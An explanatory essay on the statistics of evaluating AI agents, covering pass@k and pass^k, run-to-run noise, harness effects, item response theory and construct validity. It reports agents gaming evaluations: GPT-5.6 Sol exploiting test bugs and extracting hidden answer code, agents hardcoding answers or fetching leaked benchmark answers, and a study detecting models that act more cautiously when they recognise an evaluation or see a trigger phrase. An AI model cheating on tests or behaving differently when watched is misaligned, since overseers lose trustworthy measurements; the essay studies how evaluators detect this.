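Keeping only the number of votes nearly doubles the width of the range, because a count treats the models as interchangeable even though Claude-2 detected only 34.5% of the toxic responses. A count also combines patterns that mean different things. The only two "yes" votes came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo for 25% of the responses, but from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 for only 1%.

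In this dataset, the full pattern of votes gave the same range as the three separate rates, to four decimal places, although in principle it matters which models agree. The whole gain came from knowing which model had said "yes", and both ends of the range came from GPT-4. The full pattern could help if the evaluators had also checked how often particular combinations of votes are right, such as a joint "yes" from the two most accurate models. For a larger collection of 28,194 responses, only the vote counts remained, and the resulting range was 55.4% to 100%. Nobody could recover the individual votes, so it makes sense to store every model's vote even if the first analysis only counts them.

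The last row of the table combines both kinds of uncertainty. Knowing the models' accuracy exactly would still leave a range 21 points wide. Estimating that accuracy from a finite sample adds another 7 points, which a larger sample would reduce.

In the audit of 1,000 runs, a model judge could greatly narrow the range. If it flags 15% of the runs, catches at least 80% of violations and clears at least 95% of clean runs, the share of runs with a violation is between 11% and 19%, compared with 2% to 82% before. The 80% figure is difficult to support. Suppose the evaluators' only known violations are the 20 from a random sample of 200 runs. Even if the judge catches all 20, they can claim with 95% confidence only that it catches at least 86% of violations in general. If it missed a few, they could no longer claim 80% with the same confidence.

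### Three answers from one set of runs

Even after reading the runs, evaluators may not know how to count them. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June while estimating the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness.

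The estimate depends almost entirely on what one does with the runs in which Sol cheated:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

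The three estimates resemble an identified set because they all come from the same runs. More runs of the same kind would narrow the confidence intervals but would not help us choose between the rows. The rows also match the ways of handling unread transcripts. To measure how long a task Sol can complete honestly, we need an honest result for every run, and that result is missing wherever Sol cheated. Counting those runs as failures or successes assumes the worst or best case, respectively. Discarding them assumes that Sol would have done as well on them as on similar runs in which it did not cheat. That is doubtful, since a model may cheat mostly on tasks that it can't solve otherwise. Discarding the runs was also impractical, because it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

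Even so, the three estimates don't formally make up an identified set, which would contain every possible value of a single, defined quantity. Counting cheating as success arguably measures a different quantity, the length of tasks on which Sol can pass the tests by any means. If Sol would have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on and failed others, its horizon might lie between the highest and lowest estimates, but METR's calculations don't prove that it must. The estimates also depend on METR having detected the cheating.

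METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. To judge whether Sol could fully automate AI research, METR relied on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models.

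### Deciding with a range

The width of a range doesn't matter if every value in it leads to the same decision. Wide ranges nevertheless have a poor reputation. In 1954 the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similarly cautious calculation for surveys in which some people do not answer, and Cochran later dismissed the resulting ranges as too wide to be useful.

A firm that accepts rule violations in at most 5% of successes can reject the agent whose range is 14% to 57%, but a firm with a limit of 30% needs more information. The audit's range of 2% to 82% is much wider, but if the rule is one an agent must never break, the 20 violations are enough to reject the agent, however the evaluators chose which runs to read.

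Comparisons can also hold when the scores themselves are very uncertain. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) recalculated published results under different documented readings of what the evaluation measures. One set came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that records how often attackers get an agent to carry out their instructions. Across five ways of counting the same attacks, the attackers' success rate ranged from 14% to 67% for Gemini 2.0 and from 20% to 57% for GPT-4o-mini, and which of the two had the lower rate depended on the counting method. Claude 3.5's rate stayed between 1% and 4% and was always the lowest. These ranges exclude sampling error, which Qin and Tong treat separately. The counting method therefore does not affect which of the three models appears most resistant, but a buyer choosing between the other two would need a good reason to prefer one method.

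When the ranges overlap and the decision can't wait, a firm needs a rule for choosing. Suppose the firm cares only about clean successes, meaning runs that succeed without a violation. Agent F has a success rate of 70% and a violation rate of 40%, measured separately, so between 30% and 60% of its runs are clean successes. For another agent, G, the evaluators recorded both verdicts on every run and know that the share is 40%. Manski discusses two rules that do not require the firm to guess how likely each value in F's range is.

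The maximin rule picks the option with the best worst case, which is G, since 40% is better than 30%. The minimax-regret rule picks the option that minimises the most the firm could lose by choosing wrongly. Choosing G loses 20 points if F turns out to be at 60%, while choosing F loses only 10 if F turns out to be at 30%, so this rule picks F. If the firm can divide the work, minimax regret sends one third of the tasks to G and two thirds to F, which limits the loss to about 7 points in either case.

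Manski claims only that such choices are reasonable, because nobody can know which agent is better while the range remains. A cautious firm might prefer maximin, particularly if a bad result would be hard to reverse. But if the two teams that tested F used the same runs and kept their records, the firm should first ask them to match their verdicts run by run. That would narrow the range of 30% to 60% to a single number, which the firm could compare with G's 40%.

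## What averaging over tasks and runs hides

Averaging verdicts over tasks and runs mixes two kinds of variation. Some tasks are harder for the agent than others, and the agent may also pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. Suppose agent H always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest, while agent J solves every task with probability 0.7. Both score 70%, but they look very different when they get the same task repeatedly:

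| For a randomly chosen task | Agent H | Agent J |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a single run | 70% | 70% |
| Passes at least one of eight runs | 70% | 99.99% |
| Passes all eight runs | 70% | 5.8% |

The last two figures for J are 1 − 0.3⁸ and 0.7⁸. In general, if an agent passes a task with probability p and its runs are independent, it passes at least one of k runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and all of them with probability pᵏ. Averaging over tasks gives two common measures:

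pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = average of pᵏ.

Pass^k and pass@k both equal the ordinary score when k = 1. For larger k, the score only limits each to a range, and H and J are at the two ends. Any agent that scores 70% has a pass^8 between 5.8% and 70% and a pass@8 between 70% and 99.99%.

Pass@k matters when someone can easily pick out a good result from several, for example by running reliable tests on code. Pass^k matters more when every result takes effect without being checked, as when an agent handles customers' requests alone. H is also easier to manage than J, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

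*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, contains a real case of this kind. A Gemini model and an Opus model each attempted 25 tasks eight times. Gemini passed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times, while Opus passed 17 at least once and 6 every time. Gemini leads on pass@8, by 76% to 68%, and Opus leads on pass^8, by 24% to 0%. Gemini's lead on pass@8 is only two tasks and may be luck. Even a perfect record on one task is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, since J would pass all eight runs on about one task in 17.

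To estimate pass^k from n runs of a task, evaluators take every possible set of k runs and calculate the share in which all k passed. With 6 passes in 8 runs and k = 2, that share is 15 of 28, or 54%. Squaring the pass rate of 6/8 gives 56%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that squaring gives too high an estimate on average because it lets the same run count twice.

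### How many runs it takes

If evaluators run each task once, they can't distinguish H from J. Either agent passes a new task with probability 0.7, so both produce the same distribution of verdicts, however many tasks there are. Both also have a 5.8% chance of passing eight different tasks in a row.

A second run of each task separates them. H gets the same verdict twice on every task, while J gets one pass and one failure on 42% of tasks. But two runs are not enough for every pair of agents:

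| | Agent L | Agent P |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 40% on half the tasks, 100% on the rest | 10% on a fifth of the tasks, 85% on the rest |
| Score | 70% | 70% |
| Two runs: two passes, one, none | 58%, 24%, 18% | 58%, 24%, 18% |
| Three runs: three passes | 53% | 49% |
| pass@8 | 99% | 91% |
| pass^8 | 50% | 22% |

L and P match on everything that two runs per task can show, and a third run is needed to tell them apart. The reason is that the chance of c passes in n runs is the average over tasks of

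(n choose c) pᶜ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᶜ.

This expands to a polynomial in p with no power higher than pⁿ. The results therefore depend only on the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ, which are the first n moments of the distribution of success probabilities. L and P have the same first two moments but different third moments.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove more generally that n runs per task identify pass@k for k up to n, but usually only narrow it to a range for larger k, however many tasks the evaluators add. H and J are exceptions because, given enough tasks, two runs per task determine the whole distribution of success probabilities. If two runs never disagree, every success probability must be 0 or 1, and if the second moment equals the square of the first, every task must have the same probability.

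To measure how wide the range can be, Singh and Singh used public data in which Llama 3 models had attempted maths and programming problems 10,000 times each. They asked what an evaluator with only 16 runs per problem, but unlimited problems of the same kind, could conclude about the share left unsolved after 1,000 attempts. For the larger model on the MATH problems, that share could be anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6%. It was 3.1% in the full data. With 64 runs, the range shrank to between 3.1% and 3.2%. On the easier GSM8K problems, 16 runs gave a range of 0.2% to 0.5%. The data come from old models answering questions, not from agents, but the theorem doesn't depend on what produces the verdicts.

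Researchers often fit a curve when they lack the moments, which amounts to assuming their values. The resulting forecast can be good, but one standard curve underestimated the remaining failures on GSM8K by a factor of at least 85.

The theorem applies to evaluators who add new tasks while holding the number of runs per task fixed. Evaluators who instead keep rerunning a fixed list of tasks, and record the verdicts for each task, can estimate each task's success probability as precisely as they like.

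### Which tasks make up the 70%

If an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, there are about 2.9 × 10²⁵ possible sets of tasks it could have passed.

A buyer who compares two such agents may need to know how far their successes overlap. The Fréchet bounds put the share of tasks that both pass between 40% and 70%, so the agents disagree on between 0% and 60% of tasks. If they disagree on none, owning both completes no more tasks than owning one. If they disagree on 60%, at least one of them passes each task, so a firm that can recognise correct results could complete everything by trying both. But a firm that replaced one with the other would lose 30% of its tasks and gain a different 30%, with no change in the score.

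A rising average can also hide tasks on which an agent got worse. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after additional training by reinforcement learning, on 507 business tasks in five scenarios. The average improved in every scenario. In banking support it rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, yet the pass rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Over all five scenarios, 291 tasks improved, 126 got worse and 90 stayed the same. Some of the 126 declines are probably due to chance, since only 164 of the 417 changes were statistically significant at the 95% level.

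The same comparison shows why it helps to report several values of k. The trained model was clearly better on a single attempt, but the two versions were almost indistinguishable at pass@20. Pass^k, however, appeared to improve with training. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that training mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve some of the time, and enabled it to solve few new ones.

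The mix of tasks can also decide which agent ranks first:

| | Routine tasks | Difficult tasks | Score if 80% are routine | Score if 50% are routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Q | 90% | 30% | 78% | 60% |
| Agent T | 75% | 60% | 72% | 67.5% |

Q leads whenever more than two thirds of the tasks are routine, and T leads when fewer are. Changing the mix of tasks can therefore reverse the order even if neither agent changes. If one agent were better at both kinds of task, it would lead on any mix given to both agents. But real agents have different strengths. On Thinkingbox, the benchmark used for the Qwen comparison, no model led in every scenario.

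### How much of a score is noise

Repeating tasks makes a score more precise, but less so than the number of runs suggests. With N tasks and K runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the score as

(between + within ÷ K) ÷ N,

where "between" is the variance of p across tasks and "within" is the average of p(1 − p). This treats the tasks as random draws from a wider population. H's variance is all between tasks and J's is all within them, and both come to 0.21. With 500 tasks run once, both agents therefore have a standard error of 2 percentage points. Running each task eight times lowers J's to 0.7 points and leaves H's unchanged, because H simply repeats its earlier verdicts.

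Evaluators who treat every run as a new task will overstate the precision of their scores. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, with 20 tasks run 20 times each, this mistake gave a standard error of 2.5 points when the correct estimate was 7.3.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, measured run-to-run noise on a large scale. They gave a coding agent four scientific tasks, each with a published specialist model available, such as one that estimates the redshift of galaxies from images. The agent had to decide whether to use the specialist and then get it to work. They varied five things:

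- how much information the agent received about the specialist (4 levels)
- whether it wrote out its reasoning and kept it (3)
- how firmly its instructions told it to check its answer (4)
- its time limit (3)
- the size of its language model (3).

This gives 432 configurations. Each ran five times on each task, for a total of 8,640 runs.

On the three tasks where the specialist did better than the language model alone, an agent's score was the share of that gap it closed. Wiedmann and colleagues counted a run as a genuine attempt if it beat a trivial answer by a set margin. Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration, and the other 46% came from differences between configurations. Among all completed runs, repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for about 61% of the variance.

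These percentages depend on which configurations are compared. Noise would account for almost all of the differences among nearly identical agents, but a smaller share among agents built on a wider range of models. The noise also varied by task. On an RNA folding task, 72% of configurations finished in time in some runs but not in others, compared with 18% on a set of astronomy questions. A single run is a poor way to choose between two configurations here.

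### The same actions in a different order

An agent can also get the same result on every run while taking different actions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the consistency of outcomes and of actions separately. They tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, running each task five times. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where the model allowed it.

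Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is the share of runs that passed. A task scores 1 if all runs agree, 0.36 if four out of five do, and close to 0 near an even split. This measure depends partly on accuracy, although they describe their measures as independent of it. An agent that passes 70% of its runs must have a long-run outcome consistency between 0.16 (J's value) and 1 (H's value). At 95% accuracy, the minimum is 0.81. The score also depends on the number of runs. With only five runs per task, J would score about 0.33 on average, because small samples agree by chance more often.

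Agents with nearly the same score can still behave differently. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists two agents with accuracies of 50.3% and 49.9%. Their outcome consistency is 0.55 and 0.67, so the second repeats its successes and failures more reliably. But its actions are less consistent than the first agent's on both of the measures that Rabanser and colleagues use.

The first measure compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs of the same task, ignoring order. The second counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, and divides by the length of the longer sequence. If one run is "search, open, edit, test" and the other is "search, edit, open, test", the first measure gives a perfect 1 and the second gives 0.5.

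All 15 agents in the tracker repeat the kinds of action they take more reliably than the order. Their scores range from 0.77 to 0.90 for kinds of action and from 0.58 to 0.78 for order. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern. With these two formulas, the first score can never be lower than the second, so the size of the gap, between 0.09 and 0.19, is more informative than its direction. Order can matter a great deal in practice. For example, an agent that issues a refund before checking the customer's identity takes the same kinds of action as one that checks first.

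Rabanser and colleagues also found that outcome consistency remained low while accuracy rose over two years of model releases, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They used only one harness per benchmark, and they acknowledge that another could produce different results.

### One model in two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another. The higher score cost less to obtain, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000, according to ARC Prize. The Next Web reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the better harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the other harness.

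Each score measures a model and its harness together, so the average of 62.7% and 99.9% doesn't describe either agent. A user can't tell from these scores how well Astra will do in a third harness.

The results of Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that one generally can't find a model's own score by subtracting a fixed number of points for its harness, because the effect of each setting depends on the others. More time improved the average score of completed runs for the largest Qwen model but lowered it for the two smaller ones. Information about the specialist mattered most for the Qwen models, while the time limit mattered most for Claude Sonnet 5.

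The harness can also affect performance in ways that instructions can't. Telling agents to verify their answers hardly changed their scores, but when Wiedmann and colleagues gave two models a tool that scored a draft against the correct solution, both improved on every task. Although no real user would have such a tool, the result shows that two agents with the same model and instructions can perform very differently.

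### What publishing every verdict would fix

Many of these losses are easy to avoid. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 500 tasks ten times each. At one bit per run, the 5,000 pass-or-fail results take up 625 bytes. They complain that many papers report only pass@1, too often from a single run, and rarely say how many runs they used.

A file that gives the verdict for every task and run would answer some questions and not others:

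| Question | Do the verdicts answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which tasks did both agents pass? | Yes, for the recorded runs |
| Which agent is better on a different mix of the same kinds of task? | Yes, by reweighting the tasks |
| What are pass@k and pass^k? | Estimates for k up to the number of runs per task |
| What would happen with far more attempts? | Usually only a range, unless one assumes a model |
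| How would the agent do on kinds of task that the benchmark lacks? | No |
| How would the model do in another harness? | No |
| How did the agent pass? | No |

Estimates of pass@k and pass^k also assume that the runs are independent and take place under the same conditions, as *Bank-World* points out for pass^k. If all eight runs of a task happen on an afternoon when a tool is out of service, eight failures are weak evidence of how the agent would perform the next day. Recording the time of each run would help detect such cases.

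The last row of the table matters in practice. Princeton researchers checking their GAIA runs found many in which the agent went straight to a website that hosts the benchmark's answers.

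## What a total score says about underlying abilities

Examiners have long used right and wrong answers to estimate abilities, such as a student's ability in mathematics. Psychologists do this with statistical methods called item response theory, which treat ability as a latent trait, an unobserved quantity that explains the answers. AI researchers have adopted these methods, with agents as the test-takers and tasks as the questions.

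The simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It describes each agent by a single ability θ and each task by a single difficulty b, both on the same scale. The probability that the agent passes the task is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − θ)).

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty passes it half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it passes 73% of the time, and two units higher, 88%. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which applies a version of the model to language models' cultural knowledge, lists the model's assumptions, including that a single number per test-taker, θ, accounts for all the statistical dependence between answers. For a given θ, the probability of a set of verdicts is then the product of their separate probabilities.

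### Why the total is enough

Let x = 1 for each task that the agent passes and x = 0 for each that it fails, and let r be the number of passes. Multiplying the probabilities gives

P(pattern) = e^(rθ − Σxb) ÷ Π(1 + e^(θ − b)),

where the sum and the product run over all tasks. The denominator is the same for every pattern, and θ appears in the numerator only next to r. If we compare two patterns with the same number of passes, θ therefore cancels. Statisticians say that the total is sufficient for ability: once we know how many tasks the agent passed, knowing which ones tells us nothing more about θ.

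Take five tasks with difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and an agent that passes three of them. The usual estimate of its ability is the value of θ at which the expected number of passes is 3, which is about 0.59. This is the same for all ten ways of passing three tasks, but those ways are not equally likely:

| Tasks passed | Estimated ability | Probability, given three passes |
|---|---|---|
| The three easiest (−2, −1, 0) | 0.59 | 56% |
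| The three hardest (0, 1, 2) | 0.59 | 0.14% |

The difficulties of the passed tasks add up to −3 in the first row and 3 in the second, so the first pattern is e⁶ (about 403) times as probable as the second, whatever the agent's ability.

If the Rasch model were true of all agents, an agent's long-run score on a fixed set of tasks would determine its θ, because the expected number of passes rises with θ. That value would in turn determine the agent's probability of success on every task of known difficulty. Two agents with equal long-run scores on these tasks would therefore be the same in every respect that the model describes. Agents H and J, one of which always solves the same 70% of tasks while the other solves each task 70% of the time, could not both exist. These conclusions depend on the model's assumption that agents differ only in θ. Unlike the assumption that no agent ever hardcodes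 its answers, this one has consequences that evaluators can check if they kept the verdict for each task.

In a Rasch model, the total score is a sufficient statistic for ability, so fitting the model does not change the order of agents that all attempted the same tasks equally often. *CWE-bench* (2026) reports a Rasch model of 250 security tasks, in which each agent attempted each task four times, and the estimated abilities rank the agents in the same order as their pass rates. Fitting the model is still useful because it puts agents and tasks on the same scale. For 66 of the tasks (95% interval 48 to 78), the model predicts that the strongest agent would succeed less than half the time.

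### Patterns that do not fit

The agent that passed only the three hardest tasks has an unremarkable score, but its pattern should make us doubt that the model describes it. Psychologists measure this with person-fit statistics. A common one, l_z, starts from l, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the observed verdicts:

l_z = (l − expected value of l) ÷ standard deviation of l,

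with the expected value and standard deviation calculated at the agent's estimated ability. The three easiest passes give l_z = 1.0 and the three hardest give −4.4. Strongly negative values mark patterns that are improbable for a test-taker of that ability. Five tasks are too few for a reliable cut-off, but benchmarks usually have hundreds.

In human testing, such a pattern can point to cheating or careless answering. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it can also reveal that a language model behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation. The researchers gave chat models 196 harmful requests and counted refusals as passes. They added an instruction telling the model that this was an evaluation and that it should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction applied to every request, and in others only to the model's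 weakest category of harm or to requests containing a trigger phrase. They set the cut-off so that it would wrongly flag 10% of normal models.

Person fit flagged 90% of the runs with caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It flagged only 35% of the runs with caution throughout, because a model that is more careful everywhere looks like an ordinary model with higher ability. To detect such a model, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had to compare its ability with an earlier estimate. Using both person fit and this comparison, they caught at least 94% of the runs of each kind. They did not test models trained to evade detection.

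The same limit applies to agents that cheat. An agent that finds leaked answers to a few hard tasks may have an unusual response pattern, while one that finds the answers to all of them looks very able. Poor fit can also have innocent causes. On medical benchmarks, *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) found anomalous patterns disproportionately among weak models. A low l_z is therefore a good reason to read an agent's transcripts, but it does not identify the cause of the poor fit.

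### Two abilities behind one score

Agents may well differ in more than one ability. Suppose that passing depends on two, θ₁ for writing code and θ₂ for finding information, and that each task draws on them to different degrees, a₁ and a₂:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a₁θ₁ − a₂θ₂)).

Psychologists call a₁ and a₂ the task's loadings. Agent U is strong at code (θ₁ = 2, θ₂ = 0) and agent W is strong at finding information (θ₁ = 0, θ₂ = 2). With b = 2 throughout, they perform as follows:

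| Kind of task | a₁ | a₂ | Agent U | Agent W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws on both equally | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Mostly code | 2 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| Mostly information | 1 | 2 | 50% | 88% |

If every task is of the first kind, only the sum θ₁ + θ₂ affects the result. U and W then have the same success probability on every task, whatever its difficulty, so neither more tasks of this kind nor the full list of verdicts can separate them. Tasks of the other two kinds can, but the evaluator has to report the score for each kind separately, because U and W both score 69% on an equal mix of the two. If the loadings and difficulties are known, repeating two tasks many times is enough to determine both abilities, as long as the loadings of one task are not a multiple of the loadings of the other.

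In practice, researchers don't know the loadings and have to estimate them from the same verdicts as the abilities. This means that different pairs of abilities can fit the verdicts equally well. For example, we can replace the two abilities by their sum, "general strength", and their difference, "a leaning towards code". If we also change each task's loadings to (a₁ + a₂)/2 and (a₁ − a₂)/2, every predicted probability stays the same. Koopmans described a similar problem in economics, in which a prankster mixes the supply and demand equations into new ones that fit the data equally well. Researchers can therefore learn from the verdicts that one ability is not enough, but not which pair of abilities is the real one. They choose a version that is easy to interpret, or decide beforehand which tasks involve which ability.

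Fonseca Rivera and colleagues faced this choice when they analysed eight safety benchmarks. A single underlying factor fitted badly and explained 47% of the variation between language models, while three factors explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but they note that the names summarise patterns of correlation and are not necessarily validated. On the refusal strictness factor, scores on two tests of refusing harmful requests correlated negatively with scores on a test of answering harmless ones, so a model could raise its average across several safety benchmarks by refusing more requests of both kinds.

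### Skills that every task needs

In the formula above, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other, which is often unrealistic. For example, an agent that can't find the faulty line in a large codebase will not repair it, however well it writes code.

Cognitive diagnosis models describe this situation. They treat each skill as something that a test-taker either has or lacks, and a table called the Q-matrix records which skills each task requires. In a common version, the DINA model, a test-taker who has all the required skills passes unless it slips, and one who lacks any of them passes only by a lucky guess. Say that agents slip 10% of the time and guess successfully 5% of the time:

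| Skills the agent has | Tasks that need both | Tasks that need only finding | Tasks that need only fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Finding only | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Fixing only | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Both | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If every task in the benchmark needs both skills, the first three rows are identical. An agent that lacks one skill then scores the same as an agent that lacks the other, or both, even though each needs a different improvement.

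Psychometricians have worked out which tests avoid this problem. If the slip and guess rates are already known, it is enough that every skill has at least one task that requires that skill alone. Usually researchers have to estimate those rates too, along with the share of test-takers who have each combination of skills. *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* (2017) and *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) give conditions for that case, and the second covers tests whose Q-matrix is itself unknown. In plain words, the conditions are:

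- for each skill, some task requires that skill and no other
- at least three tasks require each skill
- after setting aside one single-skill task for each skill, no two skills are required by exactly the same remaining tasks.

Together these conditions are necessary and sufficient, provided that every combination of skills occurs among the test-takers. Many agent benchmarks are poorly suited to diagnosis by this standard because their tasks are complete jobs that require several skills at once. A benchmark designer could add tasks in which the agent only has to locate the fault, and others in which it is given the location and only has to make the repair.

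Another remedy is to keep the result of each check within a large task. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) collects results from 30 agent benchmarks. One of them contains 1,000 legal tasks with 23 to 194 checks each, and an agent passes a task only if it passes every check. The five agents tested passed 0.17% of their runs, but on average they passed 29% of the checks in a run. A reader can learn almost nothing from the pass rate alone about which parts of legal work these agents can do. The scoring rule hardly changed the agents' ranking, though, so losing the individual check results matters more for diagnosing agents than for ranking them.

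### How well one ability fits real agents

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, fitted the Rasch model to public results from four coding benchmarks. They measured fit by AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1. The model reached 0.92 to 0.95 when fitted to all the data. For new tasks, they had to predict difficulty from the task description, tests and reference solution, and their best predictors reached 0.76 to 0.84.

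An AUC above 0.9 is weaker evidence for a single ability than it seems, because tasks differ so much in difficulty that ranking successes above failures is fairly easy. For agents that were not in the training data, a method that used only each task's average pass rate, and so treated all agents alike, reached an AUC of 0.85 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.84 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

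Ge and colleagues also split an agent's ability into one number for the language model and one for the harness, and added the two. They used the sum to predict performance for new pairings of familiar models and harnesses, with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.92. The additive formula seems to conflict with the experiments of Wiedmann and colleagues, in which the effect of a harness setting depended on the model. But AUC is a weak test of the formula, because taking the larger of the two numbers instead of their sum gave nearly the same result on SWE-bench Verified (0.937, compared with 0.939 for the sum), even though the two formulas imply very different effects of a better harness on a strong model. Ge and colleagues warn that model and harness effects may stop being separable as developers train models together with specialised harnesses.

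Studies that test directly for further abilities usually find them. One extension of the Rasch model keeps a single ability but lets some tasks separate strong from weak agents more sharply than others. Passes on those tasks then count for more, so the total score is no longer sufficient. On the safety benchmarks of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the data rejected the Rasch model in favour of this extension in all eight cases. A model that is wrong in detail can still give a good ranking, however. On the agent results that Krsteski and colleagues collected, the Rasch model and its extension ranked the language models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99.

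Krsteski and colleagues then compared rankings across benchmarks. If every benchmark measured the same ability, a single dimension would explain most of the variation in how the models ranked, but it explained only 25% to 33.5%. When they combined the benchmarks into five broad groups, such as programming and office work, it explained 55%. The figures for the separate benchmarks are probably too low, because many models had not attempted all of them, and filling the gaps with average values weakens the correlations. Still, missing data is unlikely to account for all the remaining variation.

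Agents can also differ along several dimensions within a single benchmark. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) analysed the pass-or-fail results of 134 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They estimate that the agents differ along at most about eight effective dimensions, or about four after correcting for the coarseness of the data. On a function-calling benchmark with 20 listed categories, one dimension accounted for 81% of the variation, so a benchmark with many categories does not necessarily measure many abilities.

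In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) used 574 evaluation runs of a data-analysis agent, recorded as its developers kept changing it, to test whether they could estimate its pass rate on 519 questions by asking only some of them. A statistical model chose each question based on the answers so far. After 100 questions, the average error was 2.92 percentage points with the Rasch model, which assumes a single ability, and 2.94 with randomly chosen questions. With a model that allowed several abilities, the error fell to 1.97 points. Versions of the same agent therefore differed in more than one respect, and these differences were regular enough to improve the estimates.

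The differences between equally able systems are harder to interpret. Among 134 chat models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs that a 40-question test could not separate on any of the eight benchmarks, yet these pairs received different verdicts on a median of 1,052 of roughly 5,000 questions. Some of that could be luck, since two identical agents that each pass a task with 50% probability will disagree on it half the time. But when the researchers collected new answers to 500 selected questions, they could match 13 of 14 distinct models to their earlier answers. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from stable differences between the models, which a single ability can't represent.

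### What the ability is an ability to do

Even if one number explained every verdict, it would still be unclear what that number measures. Agents C and D both score 70%, C entirely by general repairs and D mostly by hardcoding. If the bugs that are harder to repair are also harder to hardcode around, both agents could fit the Rasch model perfectly and have the same θ, so the fit would not show that θ measures the ability to repair software. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), which fits the same kind of model to agents, acknowledges that estimated ability may include the effects of the harness, the tools and noise.

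Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the phenomenon it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the core of the idea to Cronbach and Meehl (1955). Because nobody can observe an ability directly, researchers examine how the tests meant to measure it relate to each other. Tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes other requirements, such as content validity, which means the tasks cover all the important aspects of the phenomenon.

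Some safety benchmarks fail these checks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that two tests of refusing harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, agreed closely (correlation 0.89), but a third, Do-Not-Answer, grouped with a test of truthfulness instead. Someone who picked a refusal benchmark by its description could therefore end up measuring something else. The equivalent check for a coding benchmark would be whether its scores agree with how well the patches handle new inputs.

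Comparing two agents, or an agent and a person, also requires measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of passing each item, whichever group they belong to. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) calls this a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations.

Suppose the five tasks from earlier have difficulties of −2 to 2 for people, but the order is exactly reversed for agents. The hardest task for people might require searching thousands of pages, and the easiest might require common sense. A person and an agent who each pass three tasks would both receive an ability estimate of 0.59, but the person will most likely have passed the three that are easiest for people, and the agent the three that are hardest for people. An evaluator could not tell from their equal totals whether the agent could do the person's work.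 An evaluator who relied on the human difficulties would also get an l_z of −4.4 for the agent and suspect it of cheating, although agents that pass three tasks most commonly pass these three.

Real difficulties are not reversed like this. Krsteski and colleagues found that, across 158 tasks, each additional unit of difficulty for agents was associated with about 2.2 times as much working time for skilled people. Tasks that take people longer are thus, on average, harder for agents too. This supports broad comparisons, but invariance must hold for every task, and an average trend can have many exceptions.

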